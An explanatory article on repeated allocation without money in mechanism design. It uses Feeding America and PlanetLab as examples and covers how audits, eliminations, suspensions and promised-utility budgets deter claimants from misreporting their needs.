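# Deterring misreports in repeated allocation by lowering later chances of winning

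## Repeated allocation without payments

Repeated allocation without payments is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people with private information. A principal repeatedly hands out something valuable to the same group of claimants. She wants it to go each time to whoever needs it most, but only the claimants know how much they need it, and she cannot charge them. She can, however, make a claimant's later chances of winning depend on what they claim today.

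Feeding America, a nonprofit that passes donated food to regional food banks, faces this problem every day. Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) gives the example of a Walmart in Georgia with 25,000 pounds of surplus tinned fruit, which could go to any of 210 food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) puts the total food allocated at about 300 million pounds a year. Until 2005 the food banks waited their turn in a queue. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, headquarters knew little about what each food bank received from local donors, so some ended up far better stocked than others. If headquarters had asked them about their needs and sent food to the neediest, each would have had a reason to exaggerate.

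Shared computers raise the same difficulty. PlanetLab, a research network of more than 800 machines at over 400 sites, split each machine's time equally among its active users, regardless of whose experiment was urgent. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) reports that demand spiked before the big conference deadlines of 2003 and 2004, users had little reason to hold back, and the system became unusable for most of them.

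### The model

Most papers on the subject share one set-up. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) describes this set-up for a principal who allocates one item per round forever. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) also covers a fixed number of rounds, T. Each round runs as follows.

1. Every claimant learns what the item is worth to them this time. This number is the claimant's value, and nobody else sees it.
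2. Every claimant reports a value to the principal. A report that differs from the true value is a misreport.
3. The principal gives the item to one claimant, or to nobody.
4. Everyone sees the reports and the outcome.

Claimants make no payments. Each claimant's value in each round is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, independently of other claimants and earlier rounds, so a bad week for a food bank doesn't help predict its next week. This independence is a strong assumption, since real needs often follow the seasons. Blanchard and Jaillet expect their method to extend to regular cycles, but they don't work out the extension. Both papers also assume that the principal knows the distributions, though not the values drawn from them. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) removes the assumption that the principal knows the distributions.

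In a hypothetical example, one truckload goes each week to one of two food banks, North or South. North's value for it is 10 or 2 with equal odds, and South's is independently 8 or 1 with equal odds. A principal who could see the values would give the truck to South when South's value is 8 and North's is 2, and to North otherwise, for an average value of 7.5 per truck.

### Why a single round fails

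Suppose the principal will only ever allocate one truck, and gives it to whoever reports the highest value. If North values the truck at 2, it gains 2 by winning and nothing by losing, and it faces no greater penalty for reporting 10 than for reporting 2. So North reports 10 whatever its need, South also reports as high as it can, and the principal learns nothing from the reports.

A more complicated rule does not help. Write P(r) for a claimant's chance of winning after report r, averaged over what the others report. A claimant with value v who reports r expects v × P(r). For any positive v, the best report is the one with the highest P, whatever v is. Truth can therefore be best for every positive value only if P is the same for every report. In that case each claimant contributes, on average, their mean value times a fixed chance of winning, so the principal does best by always choosing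 the claimant with the highest mean. North's mean is 6 and South's is 4.5, so North always gets the truck, for an average value of 6 instead of 7.5.

Blanchard and Jaillet write that one-round reports carry "virtually no information". A small exception is a claimant whose value is exactly zero, who loses nothing by admitting it. For example, a food bank with full freezers can turn down a delivery, and the principal can act on that report.

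Pareto efficiency, the usual minimum standard in economics, does not help the principal choose among claimants in this setting. In the motivating examples of *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), every allocation of the contested item is Pareto-efficient, because taking it from one claimant to give it to another leaves the first worse off.

### What a payment would do

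When payments are possible, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism solves the problem by charging the winner for the harm that winning does to the others. With a single item, that harm is the item's value to the claimant who would otherwise have received it, so the winner pays the highest losing report. Suppose South reports 8. If North's value is 2, it can still win by reporting 10, but it then pays 8 for something worth 2. If North's value is 10, the same report wins the item for 8, a gain of 2. North's report determines whether it wins but not how much it pays if it wins, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its value. Using this rule in every round always gives the item to the claimant who values it most.

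The principal often cannot use payments. Balseiro and colleagues mention shared processors, conference rooms inside an organisation and medical resources, where payment would be inconvenient, awkward or controversial. Dai and colleagues add food banks and matching volunteers to tasks, where charging could undermine the organisation's mission or worsen inequality. In a related group of models, known as money burning, the principal can make claimants give up something that no one receives. This can make claims more honest, but whatever the claimants give up is lost welfare.

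Real money was not feasible on PlanetLab, so AuYoung and colleagues gave users a virtual currency. They warn that users who can easily get plenty of it will bid arbitrarily high all the time. The currency has to be "real enough" that users would rather save some for later. Since nobody can spend it anywhere else, its only value is in future chances to win, and a claimant who spends it gives up some of those chances.

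### The terms

The table uses North and South for its examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (δ) | A number between 0 and 1 that weights next round's utility against this round's; higher means more patient | At δ = 0.9, a truck worth 10 next week counts as 9 today |
| Continuation value | The total utility a claimant expects from all later rounds, given the history so far | If North gets every later truck, it expects 6 a week, or 60 in all at δ = 0.9, counted from next week |
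| Incentive-compatible | Describes a rule under which truthful reporting is each claimant's best choice when the others report truthfully | Under strict alternation no report changes anything, so no lie pays |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | A set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history, given consistent beliefs | North must still want to follow its strategy in week 30, after nine losses in a row |
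| Commitment | The principal's ability to bind herself in advance to a rule, including its punishments | Having barred North from five trucks, she withholds the fifth even if North's need that week is 10 |
| First-best | The allocation the principal would choose if she knew every claimant's true value | The truck goes to whichever food bank has the higher value, for an average of 7.5 |
| Regret | The total welfare lost over all rounds compared with the first-best | Always choosing North loses 1.5 a week, or 78 over 52 weeks |

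Incentive compatibility is of little use by itself. Strict alternation is incentive compatible but yields 5.25 a week, less than always choosing North. Incentive compatibility also makes truth-telling an equilibrium without ruling out others in which everyone lies because everyone else does.

Blanchard and Jaillet divide regret by the number of rounds, while Dai and colleagues report the total, so a loss of 1/√T in the first paper corresponds to √T in the second. Some models have infinitely many rounds with discounting, and others have T rounds without it. Blanchard and Jaillet show that for many purposes 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, can be treated like 1/T, so a claimant with δ = 0.98 is roughly comparable to one with 50 rounds left. The comparison fails in some cases because a fixed last round has no later chances of winning to reduce.

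### Testing one lie at a time

A claimant who plans ahead can misreport in many ways. North could exaggerate every third week, only after a loss, or only once South has run out of luck. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so checking every plan is infeasible. By the one-shot deviation principle, a standard tool for repeated games, it is enough to check single lies. If no claimant can gain, after any history, by lying once and then reporting truthfully, longer plans of lies don't help either.

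If a plan contains finitely many lies, the last one is a single lie followed by honest reports, which the test has already shown gains nothing. Replacing it with the truth therefore leaves the plan at least as good, with one lie fewer, and repeating this step removes every lie. In a plan with infinitely many lies, discounting makes the distant ones worth almost nothing today. If such a plan gained anything, a plan with only finitely many of its lies would gain too, which the first case rules out.

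Balseiro and colleagues build this test into their rule. In slightly simplified notation, let W(r) be the continuation value that follows a report r, averaged, like P(r), over the others' truthful reports. Truth passes if, for every true value v and every report r,

v·P(v) + δ·W(v) ≥ v·P(r) + δ·W(r).

A misreport changes the claimant's chance of winning today and the expected value of later rounds, W, and the claimant weighs one against the other. A single round is the case δ = 0, where W drops out and only today's chance matters. Values are drawn afresh each round, so today's need does not predict tomorrow's. An honest claimant and a liar who send the same report therefore face the same future, and W depends only on the report. If needs persisted, claimants with different true needs could expect different futures after the same report, and the principal would have to work out each one separately.

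The test must also hold after histories that include earlier lies. Otherwise, a claimant who had lied once might do best to keep lying.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

Folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, give a general answer to how well a principal can do by making future allocations depend on past reports. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, studied repeated games in which players see only a public outcome that is an imperfect signal of what the others did. They gave conditions under which any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as they could guarantee for themselves can arise in equilibrium, provided that players discount the future little enough. Their central condition is that there are ways of playing in which deviations by two different players never lead to the same odds over public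 outcomes, so that the record provides statistical evidence of who deviated.

The theorem applies to mechanism design. Balseiro and colleagues explain that, for allocation, it implies that sufficiently patient claimants can get arbitrarily close to the first-best if values can take only finitely many levels. North and South could average 7.49 a week if δ is close enough to 1.

The theorem does not give the principal a rule she could use in practice. Balseiro and colleagues note that even under a simple instruction such as "the highest report wins", it is hard to work out how claimants would have to report to sustain such an outcome. The theorem also does not give the amount of welfare lost at realistic levels of patience.

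*How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) shows that, for repeated games in general, the distance between the set of equilibrium payoffs and its limit as δ approaches 1 shrinks at least as fast as (1 − δ)^1/2 when players observe each other's actions, and (1 − δ)^1/4 when they see only noisy public signals. At 1 − δ = 2%, a common choice in macroeconomics, these rates give about 14% and 38%. Each is multiplied by a constant that depends on the game, so the figures are rough orders of magnitude, not forecasts, and many games do better than the worst case. Still, an outcome with a loss of that order is hard to call "nearly efficient".

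Later results for allocation are more favorable. For two claimants whose values are spread smoothly over a range, Balseiro and colleagues give an explicit rule with a loss of order 1 − δ and prove that no rule converges faster. Blanchard and Jaillet show that the loss can be kept to order √(1 − δ) or less for any number of claimants and any bounded distributions. Smooth distributions allow the faster rate, but when values take just a few levels, as North's and South's do, the principal can usually achieve only the slower one.

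### Prices and punishments

A principal can deter misreports by routinely lowering claimants' later chances of winning, or by threatening to lower them as a punishment for misreporting. The first method also reduces honest claimants' chances, while the second is meant to leave them unaffected.

Every high report lowers the claimant's later chances of winning, whether or not the report is true. Suppose the highest report wins and South is honest. If North reports 10, it wins for certain, and if it reports 2, it wins half the time. The extra half-chance is worth 1 to North when its need is 2, and 5 when its need is 10. So if reporting 10 makes North lose later chances worth between 1 and 5 in today's terms, North will report truthfully in both cases. The principal never has to find out whether a particular claim was true. In the rule of Balseiro and colleagues, a higher report raises the claimant's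 chance of winning now but lowers their promised utility, a running account of what they are owed. A lower promised utility gives their later reports less weight. Feeding America introduced a similar deterrent in 2005, when food banks began to bid for truckloads in a "fake" currency called shares. A food bank that spends shares on one load has fewer left for the next.

Lowering later chances of winning also hurts honest claimants. North has a true need of 10 in about half of all weeks, and each time it reports this, its later chances fall. As a result, the truck goes to South on some later day when North needs it more, so welfare falls even though nobody has lied.

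The principal punishes an agent only when something suggests a lie. In the simplest scheme in Dai and colleagues, the highest report wins, and after the award the principal audits the winner with a fixed probability. An audit reveals the winner's true value, and a single proven misreport leads to elimination, which is permanent exclusion. North could honestly claim 10 every other week for years and lose nothing. If the threat of elimination deters everyone from lying, the principal never has to carry it out and only has to run the audits.

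But this requires evidence, which varies in strength. An accurate audit proves that a claimant lied. Dai and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Yin and others in which all claimants share one distribution, so the principal can compare a claimant's reports with everyone else's and spot someone whose needs look improbably high. This comparison will sometimes cast suspicion on an honest claimant who has had a bad run. Commitment also matters more here, because eliminating North hurts the principal too, by removing the food bank that most often has the greatest need.

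The two methods also require different knowledge. Calculating the range of 1 to 5 required knowing how often South's value is 8, and a principal who got that frequency wrong could set a charge that encourages lies or deters honest claims. Dai and colleagues raise this objection to price schemes in general. They add that past reports are a poor source for estimating the distributions of values, because claimants may have misreported under the old rules. Elimination after a proven lie requires none of these numbers, but the principal must be able to observe the truck's true value after it arrives.

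## When a lower chance of winning later outweighs a win today

A threat to punish lies has to pass the same test as any other rule: no claimant may gain from a single misreport. Putting today's terms of that test on one side and the later ones on the other gives

v × (P(r) − P(v)) ≤ δ × (W(v) − W(r)).

The left side is what a claimant with true value v gains today by reporting r instead. Call this gain g. Suppose a report affects the future in only one way, by changing the chance that the principal punishes the claimant, and that the punishment takes away continuation value worth L in today's terms. If she punishes with probability q(lie) after the lie and q(truth) after the truth, the threat deters the lie when

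g ≤ (q(lie) − q(truth)) × L.

The gain g depends on how likely the claimant was to win honestly. If four claimants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the item goes to the highest report, an honest claimant with value v wins when the other three all have lower values, which has probability v³. Claiming 1 guarantees a win, so the lie gains v × (1 − v³). This gain is 0.10 for a value of 0.1 and 0.14 for a value of 0.95, but it peaks at 0.47 for a value of about 0.63, so claimants with middling values are the most tempted to lie. A threat that works in ordinary rounds can also fail when an unusually valuable item comes up, because g rises and L does not.

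How well a given punishment deters lying depends only on how much likelier it is after a lie than after a truthful report. An accurate audit never leads to the punishment of an honest claimant, so q(truth) is zero. A statistical test that flags 40% of liars and 15% of honest claimants deters no better than an audit that catches 25% of liars, because the difference is 25 percentage points in both cases. If the principal punished everyone after a bad year, the two chances would be equal and the punishment would not deter lying.

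L is small when the claimant expects to win little in later rounds, cares little about them, will be gone by then, or doubts that the principal will carry out the punishment.

### How much future the threat needs

Dai and colleagues scale all values between 0 and 1. Their principal does not know the distributions, so she has to allow for a gain of up to 1 from a misreport. With accurate audits and elimination as the punishment, the condition becomes that the chance of detection times the claimant's continuation value must be at least 1.

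The four claimants in the example share an average of 0.8 per round if they are honest, so each expects 0.2 per round. With 100 rounds left, an eliminated claimant loses an expected 20, so a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter a lie that would gain 1. With 10 rounds left the loss is 2, and the chance has to be 50%. With 5 left the loss is 1, and detection has to be certain. With 4 left the loss is 0.8, so even if the principal catches every lie, elimination deters only claimants who would gain less than 0.8.

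If the rounds go on forever, discounting keeps the total value of the later rounds finite. At δ = 0.95, they are worth 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 today, and the principal needs a detection chance of about 26%. The required chance is sensitive to patience. At δ = 0.99, the later rounds are worth 19.8 and a detection chance of about 5% is enough. At δ = 0.8, they are worth 0.8, the same as four undiscounted rounds, and no detection chance is high enough.

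### Elimination, suspension and reduced odds

The principal can also suspend a claimant for m rounds, or reduce the claimant's odds without excluding them. At δ = 0.95, a claimant suspended for m rounds loses 3.8 × (1 − 0.95^m). If the principal instead ignores the claimant's reports in a random half of all later rounds, the claimant loses half of 3.8, or 1.9. The table gives the chance of detection that each punishment needs to deter a misreport that gains the claimant 1, assuming the principal never punishes an honest claimant.

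| Punishment | Continuation value lost | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 3.80 | 26% |
| Suspension for 50 rounds | 3.51 | 29% |
| Suspension for 20 rounds | 2.44 | 41% |
| Suspension for 10 rounds | 1.52 | 66% |
| Suspension for 5 rounds | 0.86 | Fails even at 100% |
| Odds halved permanently | 1.90 | 53% |
| Odds cut by a quarter permanently | 0.95 | Fails even at 100% |

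Permanently halving a participant's odds of winning deters misreports as much as suspending them for between 13 and 14 rounds. A 50-round suspension deters almost as well as elimination, because rounds that far off are worth little today.

Lowering an agent's chance of winning can reduce its expected value by a different proportion. Under the first-best allocation, North wins every week when its need is 10 and half of the weeks when its need is 2, or three weeks in four overall. If the principal punished North by refusing it the truck whenever its need was 2, North would lose a third of its wins but only 0.5 of its expected weekly value of 5.5.

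Punishments also differ in how hard they make it to deter the next lie. A claimant whose odds are permanently halved has only 1.9 left to lose, so the principal has to check them twice as often as before. A suspended claimant cannot gain by lying during the suspension, because the principal ignores their reports, and afterwards they again have the full 3.8 to lose.

### The harshest credible punishment

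*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that one punishment per player is enough, even for deviations from a punishment. Players can sustain any perfect equilibrium course of play by answering every deviation by a given player with the perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. This works because the worst credible punishment deters any deviation that a milder one deters. The harshest credible punishments therefore support the most cooperation.

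A punishment is credible if everyone, including the player being punished, is willing to go along with it when the time comes. A player tempted to resist may accept the punishment if resisting would restart it.

The harshest credible punishment can be short. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (Carroll, 2021) gives the example of a firm that earns 4 a round from selling good products and could earn 6 once by cutting quality. If buyers respond by reverting forever to the game's ordinary one-round outcome, where the firm earns 3, the firm loses 1 a round, which deters it from cutting quality only if δ is at least 2/3. Alternatively, the firm must spend one round making worthless products at a loss of 2 before good business resumes. It earns 6 less than usual in that round, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least 1/3. If the firm refuses, the punishment starts again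 the next round.

In allocation without payments, a claimant's utility from a round cannot fall below zero unless the principal can impose some burden, such as pointless paperwork. Without such burdens, elimination is the harshest punishment available, because it gives the claimant zero in every later round. The claimant cannot resist elimination, so the threat's credibility depends only on the principal's commitment to it.

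### Punishing honest claimants by mistake

Severe punishment does no harm as long as the principal never punishes an honest claimant, but it can lower payoffs when mistakes happen. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled online communities as a large population whose members meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If everyone defects forever once anyone has defected, any positive chance of accidental defection makes the average payoff over time zero, because someone eventually slips. If players instead defect only against the person who slipped, and only for one round, they earn at least 1 − 2ε per round, where ε is the chance of a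 slip. This holds if ε is below 10% and fewer than 30% of members leave each round.

Elimination punishes only the accused, but wrongful accusations add up too. Suppose a check exposes 90% of lies and wrongly accuses each honest claimant in 2% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the principal would eliminate about 87% of the claimants who never lied. At δ = 0.95, the risk of wrongful elimination lowers an honest claimant's continuation value from 3.8 to 2.75. The risk of a wrongful nine-round suspension would lower it only to 3.33. Suspension would still deter a lie that gains 1, because a suspended claimant loses 1.23 and lying raises the chance of suspension by 88 percentage points, for an expected loss of 1.08. Elimination deters far more than the principal needs, so it harms honest claimants more than necessary.

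She could get the same averages by eliminating a random 37% of the accused and letting the rest go, but then a few honest claimants would lose every later chance of winning. A suspension spreads the harm among more of them, and she can end it early if she discovers her mistake. Wrongful eliminations also hurt her, because without North the average value falls from 7.5 to 4.5 a week.

### A known last round

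In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect in that round because neither can retaliate afterward. In the round before, both know that nothing they do can change the last round, so they defect then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

People in laboratory experiments don't fully follow this argument. Backward induction predicts defection from the first round, whatever the payoffs and length of the game. But Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analyzed earlier experiments, ran a new one, and found that payoffs and length significantly affected how much players cooperated at first.

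Unravelling happens only if the outcome of the last round does not depend on earlier rounds. A principal who has committed to eliminating liars makes it depend on past reports, because an eliminated claimant gets nothing in the last round and an honest one may still win. Claimants therefore report honestly until the remaining rounds are worth too little to outweigh the gain from lying now.

If each later round were worth 0.2 to a claimant, certain detection would keep claimants honest as long as at least five rounds followed the current one. But the closing rounds are worth less than that, because the threat no longer works in them. Suppose that in those rounds all four claimants report 1 and the principal, who has stopped checking, gives the item at random to someone who has not been caught. Each claimant then expects 0.125 per round, so a continuation value of 1 requires eight later rounds.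 Claimants therefore misreport in the last eight rounds instead of the last five, but no earlier. In those eight rounds the average value of an award falls from 0.8 to 0.5, for a total loss of 2.4 whether the scheme runs for 20 rounds or 2,000.

Dai and colleagues find the same pattern when claimants differ. Once a claimant's expected future utility falls below about 1, auditing every award no longer deters every lie, so the principal cannot enforce honesty for that claimant. If she still audits every award at that stage, each claimant can win by lying only once before she eliminates them, so the loss stays bounded however long the scheme runs.

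Without commitment, the unravelling returns. In the last week, as in a single round, the principal does best by giving the truck to North whatever the reports, even if she caught North lying the week before. North knows this, so the threat to exclude it does not deter it from lying, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. She could exclude one of the food banks in the last week without doing worse only if both had the same average need.

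The principal can also avoid announcing a last round. If each round has a 5% chance of being the last, a claimant always expects 19 more rounds, however long the scheme has run. The continuation value is then 3.8, the same as in the endless version with δ = 0.95, and claimants never reach a closing phase in which they know they can lie safely.

### Claimants with little to lose

A claimant who rarely wins is hard to deter because it has little to lose and often much to gain from lying. South wins only when its need is 8 and North's is 2, which happens one week in four, so honesty is worth 2 a week to it. When its need is 8, it wins half the time by telling the truth and always by claiming 11, so the lie gains it 4 on average. Honesty is worth 5.5 a week to North, which can gain at most 1 from a lie. If a claimant caught lying is eliminated with 20 weeks left, a detection chance of about 1%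 is enough to deter North, but deterring South takes 10%.

Auditing winners limits the damage from such claimants. With a 5% audit probability, a persistent liar wins about 20 times on average before the principal catches them, and each win reduces welfare by at most 1. Eliminating them loses little welfare, since a claimant with much future value to lose would not have lied. If the principal can estimate how much claimants have to lose, she can do better by auditing them more often when they have less to lose.

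Someone who needs the item only once, such as a patient who needs a single course of a scarce drug, has a continuation value of zero from the start. The principal therefore cannot deter them from misreporting by lowering their later chances of winning, even if she runs the scheme for decades with other patients.

A claimant who is about to leave has no later chances of winning to lose. This is harder for the principal to handle than a last round that everyone shares, because she doesn't know whom to watch. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem by assuming that players do not know in advance when they will exit, and they note that players who choose their own exit may defect just before it. They point to work by Tadelis in which departing players can privately sell their names, which gives them a reason to protect a good record to the end. Where the principal bans payments, letting a successor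 inherit the record could have a similar effect, since a departing manager who cares about their department would still have a reason not to misreport.

A claimant who can return under a new name escapes most punishments. L is then only the difference between what an established claimant and a newcomer can expect. If newcomers get full odds at once, the difference is zero and the principal cannot deter any lie. Friedman and Resnick show that communities can restore cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues". In their model, this means that established members sometimes defect against newcomers who cooperate. In allocation, the equivalent is a waiting period for every new name. With a 50% chance of detection and δ = 0.95, deterring a gain of 1 takes a wait of 15 rounds, so genuine newcomers lose 2.04 of the 3.8 they could otherwise expect.

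Distrusting all newcomers lowers the average payoff, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes. The loss grows with turnover. If 5% of members leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.97 of what full cooperation would give, and if 20% leave, it is about 0.89. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* similarly finds that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, is stable against players who keep changing their identity only if a new identity costs enough.

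An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee high enough to deter rich members will keep poor ones out. They prefer to limit each person to one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies a single pseudonym, using encryption that prevents it from learning which one. In their model this restores almost full cooperation, because members always defect against anyone without a certificate. A principal who knows her claimants, as Feeding America knows its food banks, doesn't need any of these measures.

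### When nobody can specify the future

To calculate L, a claimant has to know how often the item will come, how much it will be worth and who else will want it. Food donations dry up and new claimants arrive, and both sides may be unable to put probabilities on such changes. Carroll (*Econometrica*, Volume 94, Issue 2, 2026) studies incentives in this situation. Players know which games could come up and see each round's game before they act, but they don't know which games will follow. Carroll requires strategies to remain an equilibrium for every possible sequence of games, a condition called ex-post perfect equilibrium. The later loss therefore has to outweigh g in every possible future, not just on average.

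Suppose a food bank expects to gain 0.2 per round in ordinary times and 0.05 in lean times, with δ = 0.95, and could gain 1 by lying today. If ordinary and lean rounds are equally likely, its continuation value is about 2.4, so a 42% chance of detection is enough to deter the lie. But if every later round might be lean, the food bank is only sure to lose 0.95 if caught, which is less than the 1 it could gain. The threat then fails Carroll's test even if detection is certain.

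Uncertainty about which game will come up can also destroy cooperation that would survive in each game on its own. In a second version of Carroll's example, the round of worthless production costs the firm 3 instead of 2. Cooperation is possible for δ of at least 1/3 if the first version comes up every round, and at least 3/8 if the second does. When either could come up, δ has to be at least 3/7. At δ = 0.4, the firm would therefore cooperate in either game but not when it is uncertain which will come. Cooperation fails because the firm might have to accept the costlier punishment today while expecting only the first version from then on. In that version it can lose at most 4 a round, worth 2.67 today, which is less than the 3 it saves by refusing. The firm would refuse the punishment, so the threat of it can't keep the firm from cutting quality.

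Carroll describes the limit on what players can sustain as a limit on debt. Each time the long-run player resists a temptation, the others owe that player a better future than cheating would bring. Whatever they have not repaid by the next round grows by a factor of 1/δ, and the total must always be at least as large as the latest temptation. A course of play is sustainable if the debt never exceeds the largest gap between reward and punishment that the players can guarantee whatever games come. A principal could exceed this limit by asking a claimant to hold back through several lean seasons in a row, each time promising better odds later.

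The result applies to one player who cares about the future, facing others who don't or who are fully committed. It therefore covers one claimant facing a committed principal, but not several claimants who must be willing to punish one another. Punishing one claimant may mean asking another to give something up today in return for a reward tomorrow, and in tomorrow's game there may be no way to reward that player without also rewarding the one who cheated. There may then be no single punishment that works best in every future. Krasikov and Lamba (2023), in *Uncertain repeated games*, extend the analysis to several long-run players. They show that punishments that work in every future exist if the players are patient enough and the games make it possible to reward those who carry out punishments. One of their constructions keeps a running count of each player's temptations to deviate and changes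 the plan when the count reaches a cap.

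## Charging every claim against later allocations, with no checking

Suspension and elimination deter lies only if the principal has some chance of detecting a lie, which it often does not. For example, once a food bank has handed out a truckload of tinned fruit, headquarters cannot tell whether the need was as great as the food bank reported. The principal can still discourage exaggeration by making every claim, true or false, lower the claimant's later chances of winning.

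Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, worked out the best way to do this with one claimant. In each round, the principal can supply one unit of a perishable good at a cost c, which lies between the claimant's two possible values for it, high (h) and low (l). She wants to supply the unit only when the value is high, but the claimant wants it every time. She never learns the true value. One of their examples is a hospital ward where patients can call a nurse. Patients enjoy the attention even when their need isn't urgent, so answering every call overwhelms the nurses, but ignoring calls may mean missing an emergency. In the food bank case, the cost can stand for what the truck would be worth to another food bank.

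Guo and Hörner illustrate the model with h = 0.6, l = 0.4, c = 0.5, a 60% chance (q) of a high value in each round, and δ = 0.95. The claimant's average value, μ, is 0.52. Under the first-best, the principal supplies the unit only in high rounds and earns 0.06 per round on average. If she ignores the reports, she earns 0.02 by always supplying the unit and nothing by never supplying it.

### One number instead of a history

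After 20 rounds there are more than a million possible sequences of high and low reports, and a rule could treat each one differently. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) avoids tracking whole sequences in repeated contracts between a principal and an agent who both discount the future. It summarises the past in one number, the agent's expected utility from then on, which reduces the many-period problem to a single-period one. *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) uses the same method for a borrower whose income the lender cannot see.

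This number is the promised utility, U. Guo and Hörner multiply all totals by 1 − δ, so U is an average per round. A promise of 0.36 is worth the same to the claimant as receiving 0.36 in every round, or 0.36/0.05 = 7.2 in total. U lies between 0, the claimant's payoff if the principal never supplies the unit again, and 0.52, their payoff if she always does.

A single number is enough because, when values are independent, an honest claimant and a liar face the same future. Two histories that lead to the same promise therefore leave the claimant in the same position, and the principal would gain nothing by treating them differently.

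### Two truth-telling constraints and a promise

For each report, the rule sets the probability of supplying the unit now (ph after a high report, pl after a low one) and the promise from the next round onward (Uh or Ul). A claimant with a high value reports it truthfully if

(1 − δ)·ph·h + δ·Uh ≥ (1 − δ)·pl·h + δ·Ul,

and a claimant with a low value does so if

(1 − δ)·pl·l + δ·Ul ≥ (1 − δ)·ph·l + δ·Uh.

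The principal also has to deliver what she owes. Averaged over the two values, the unit today and the promises for later must add up to U:

U = (1 − δ)·(q·ph·h + (1 − q)·pl·l) + δ·(q·Uh + (1 − q)·Ul).

This is the promise-keeping constraint. Without it, she could deter any lie by promising rewards that she never pays.

The best rule supplies the unit after a high report and withholds it after a low one for as long as the promise allows. The principal must eventually deliver the promised utility, and she does so at the lowest cost in high rounds, because a unit costs her 0.5 in any round but is worth 0.6 in a high round and 0.4 in a low one. She gains nothing by waiting past a high round, since no later value can be higher.

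With ph = 1 and pl = 0, the two truth-telling constraints reduce to

l ≤ δ·(Ul − Uh)/(1 − δ) ≤ h.

The middle term is the total, in today's terms, that a claimant loses later by making a claim. It has to be at least 0.4 to deter a low-value claimant and at most 0.6 to avoid deterring a high-value one. The same reasoning gave the range of 1 to 5 for North's later losses.

Guo and Hörner show that the principal should charge the minimum, 0.4. The low type's constraint then holds with equality, while the high type gains 0.2 by telling the truth. A larger charge would push Uh and Ul further apart, and the principal loses from that spread because her payoff is a concave function of the promise. This means she does at least as well with the average of two promises as with a coin toss between them. Otherwise she could do better by offering the coin toss, which the claimant would accept because they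 care only about the average.

At a charge of exactly 0.4, a low-value claimant is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the model assumes that they tell the truth. A principal who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can charge a little more, though this slightly lowers her payoff.

Since claiming is as good as honesty for a low-value claimant, the promise must be worth what the claimant would get by claiming whatever their value. That is μ on average today and Uh afterwards, so U = (1 − δ)·μ + δ·Uh, which gives

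Uh = (U − (1 − δ)·μ)/δ.

A claimant who reported a low value whatever the truth would get only Ul, starting next round. Honesty beats this by h − l when the value is high and by nothing when it is low, so U = (1 − δ)·q·(h − l) + δ·Ul, and

Ul = (U − (1 − δ)·q·(h − l))/δ.

### What one claim costs

Suppose the principal owes 0.36, which is what the claimant would get under the first-best. After a high report, she supplies the unit and the promise falls to (0.36 − 0.05 × 0.52)/0.95, or about 0.352. After a low report, she keeps the unit and the promise rises to (0.36 − 0.05 × 0.12)/0.95, or about 0.373.

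The gap between the two promises is 0.021, which is worth 0.020 today after discounting. A low-value claimant who lies gains a unit worth 0.4, or 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 in the same per-round terms, so the gain exactly offsets the loss. A high-value claimant who gave up the unit would lose 0.030 and gain only 0.020 in later utility, so they claim it.

*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes the same rule as a budget. In each round the principal deducts a fixed fee of 0.006, deducts another 0.020 if the claimant takes the unit, and then adds 5.3% interest to what remains. The fixed fee accounts for the gain a high-value claimant makes when they are charged 0.4 for a unit worth 0.6. This gain of 0.2 occurs in 60% of rounds, so it averages 0.12 per round, and the fee is 5% of that average.

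### Getting every unit or none

Interest makes the budget unstable. At a budget of 0.36, interest exactly covers an honest claimant's average charges of 0.018 per round. Above that level the budget tends to grow, and below it the budget tends to shrink. Below 0.12, it shrinks even when the claimant takes nothing, because the fixed fee alone exceeds the interest.

Starting from 0.36, 23 high values in a row use up the budget, and the principal never supplies the unit again. Ten low values in a row raise the promise to 0.52, which she can keep only by supplying the unit in every later round, whatever the claimant reports. Most claimants have a mix of high and low values and take longer, but Guo and Hörner prove that every claimant reaches one of these two outcomes with probability 1. They call this polarisation.

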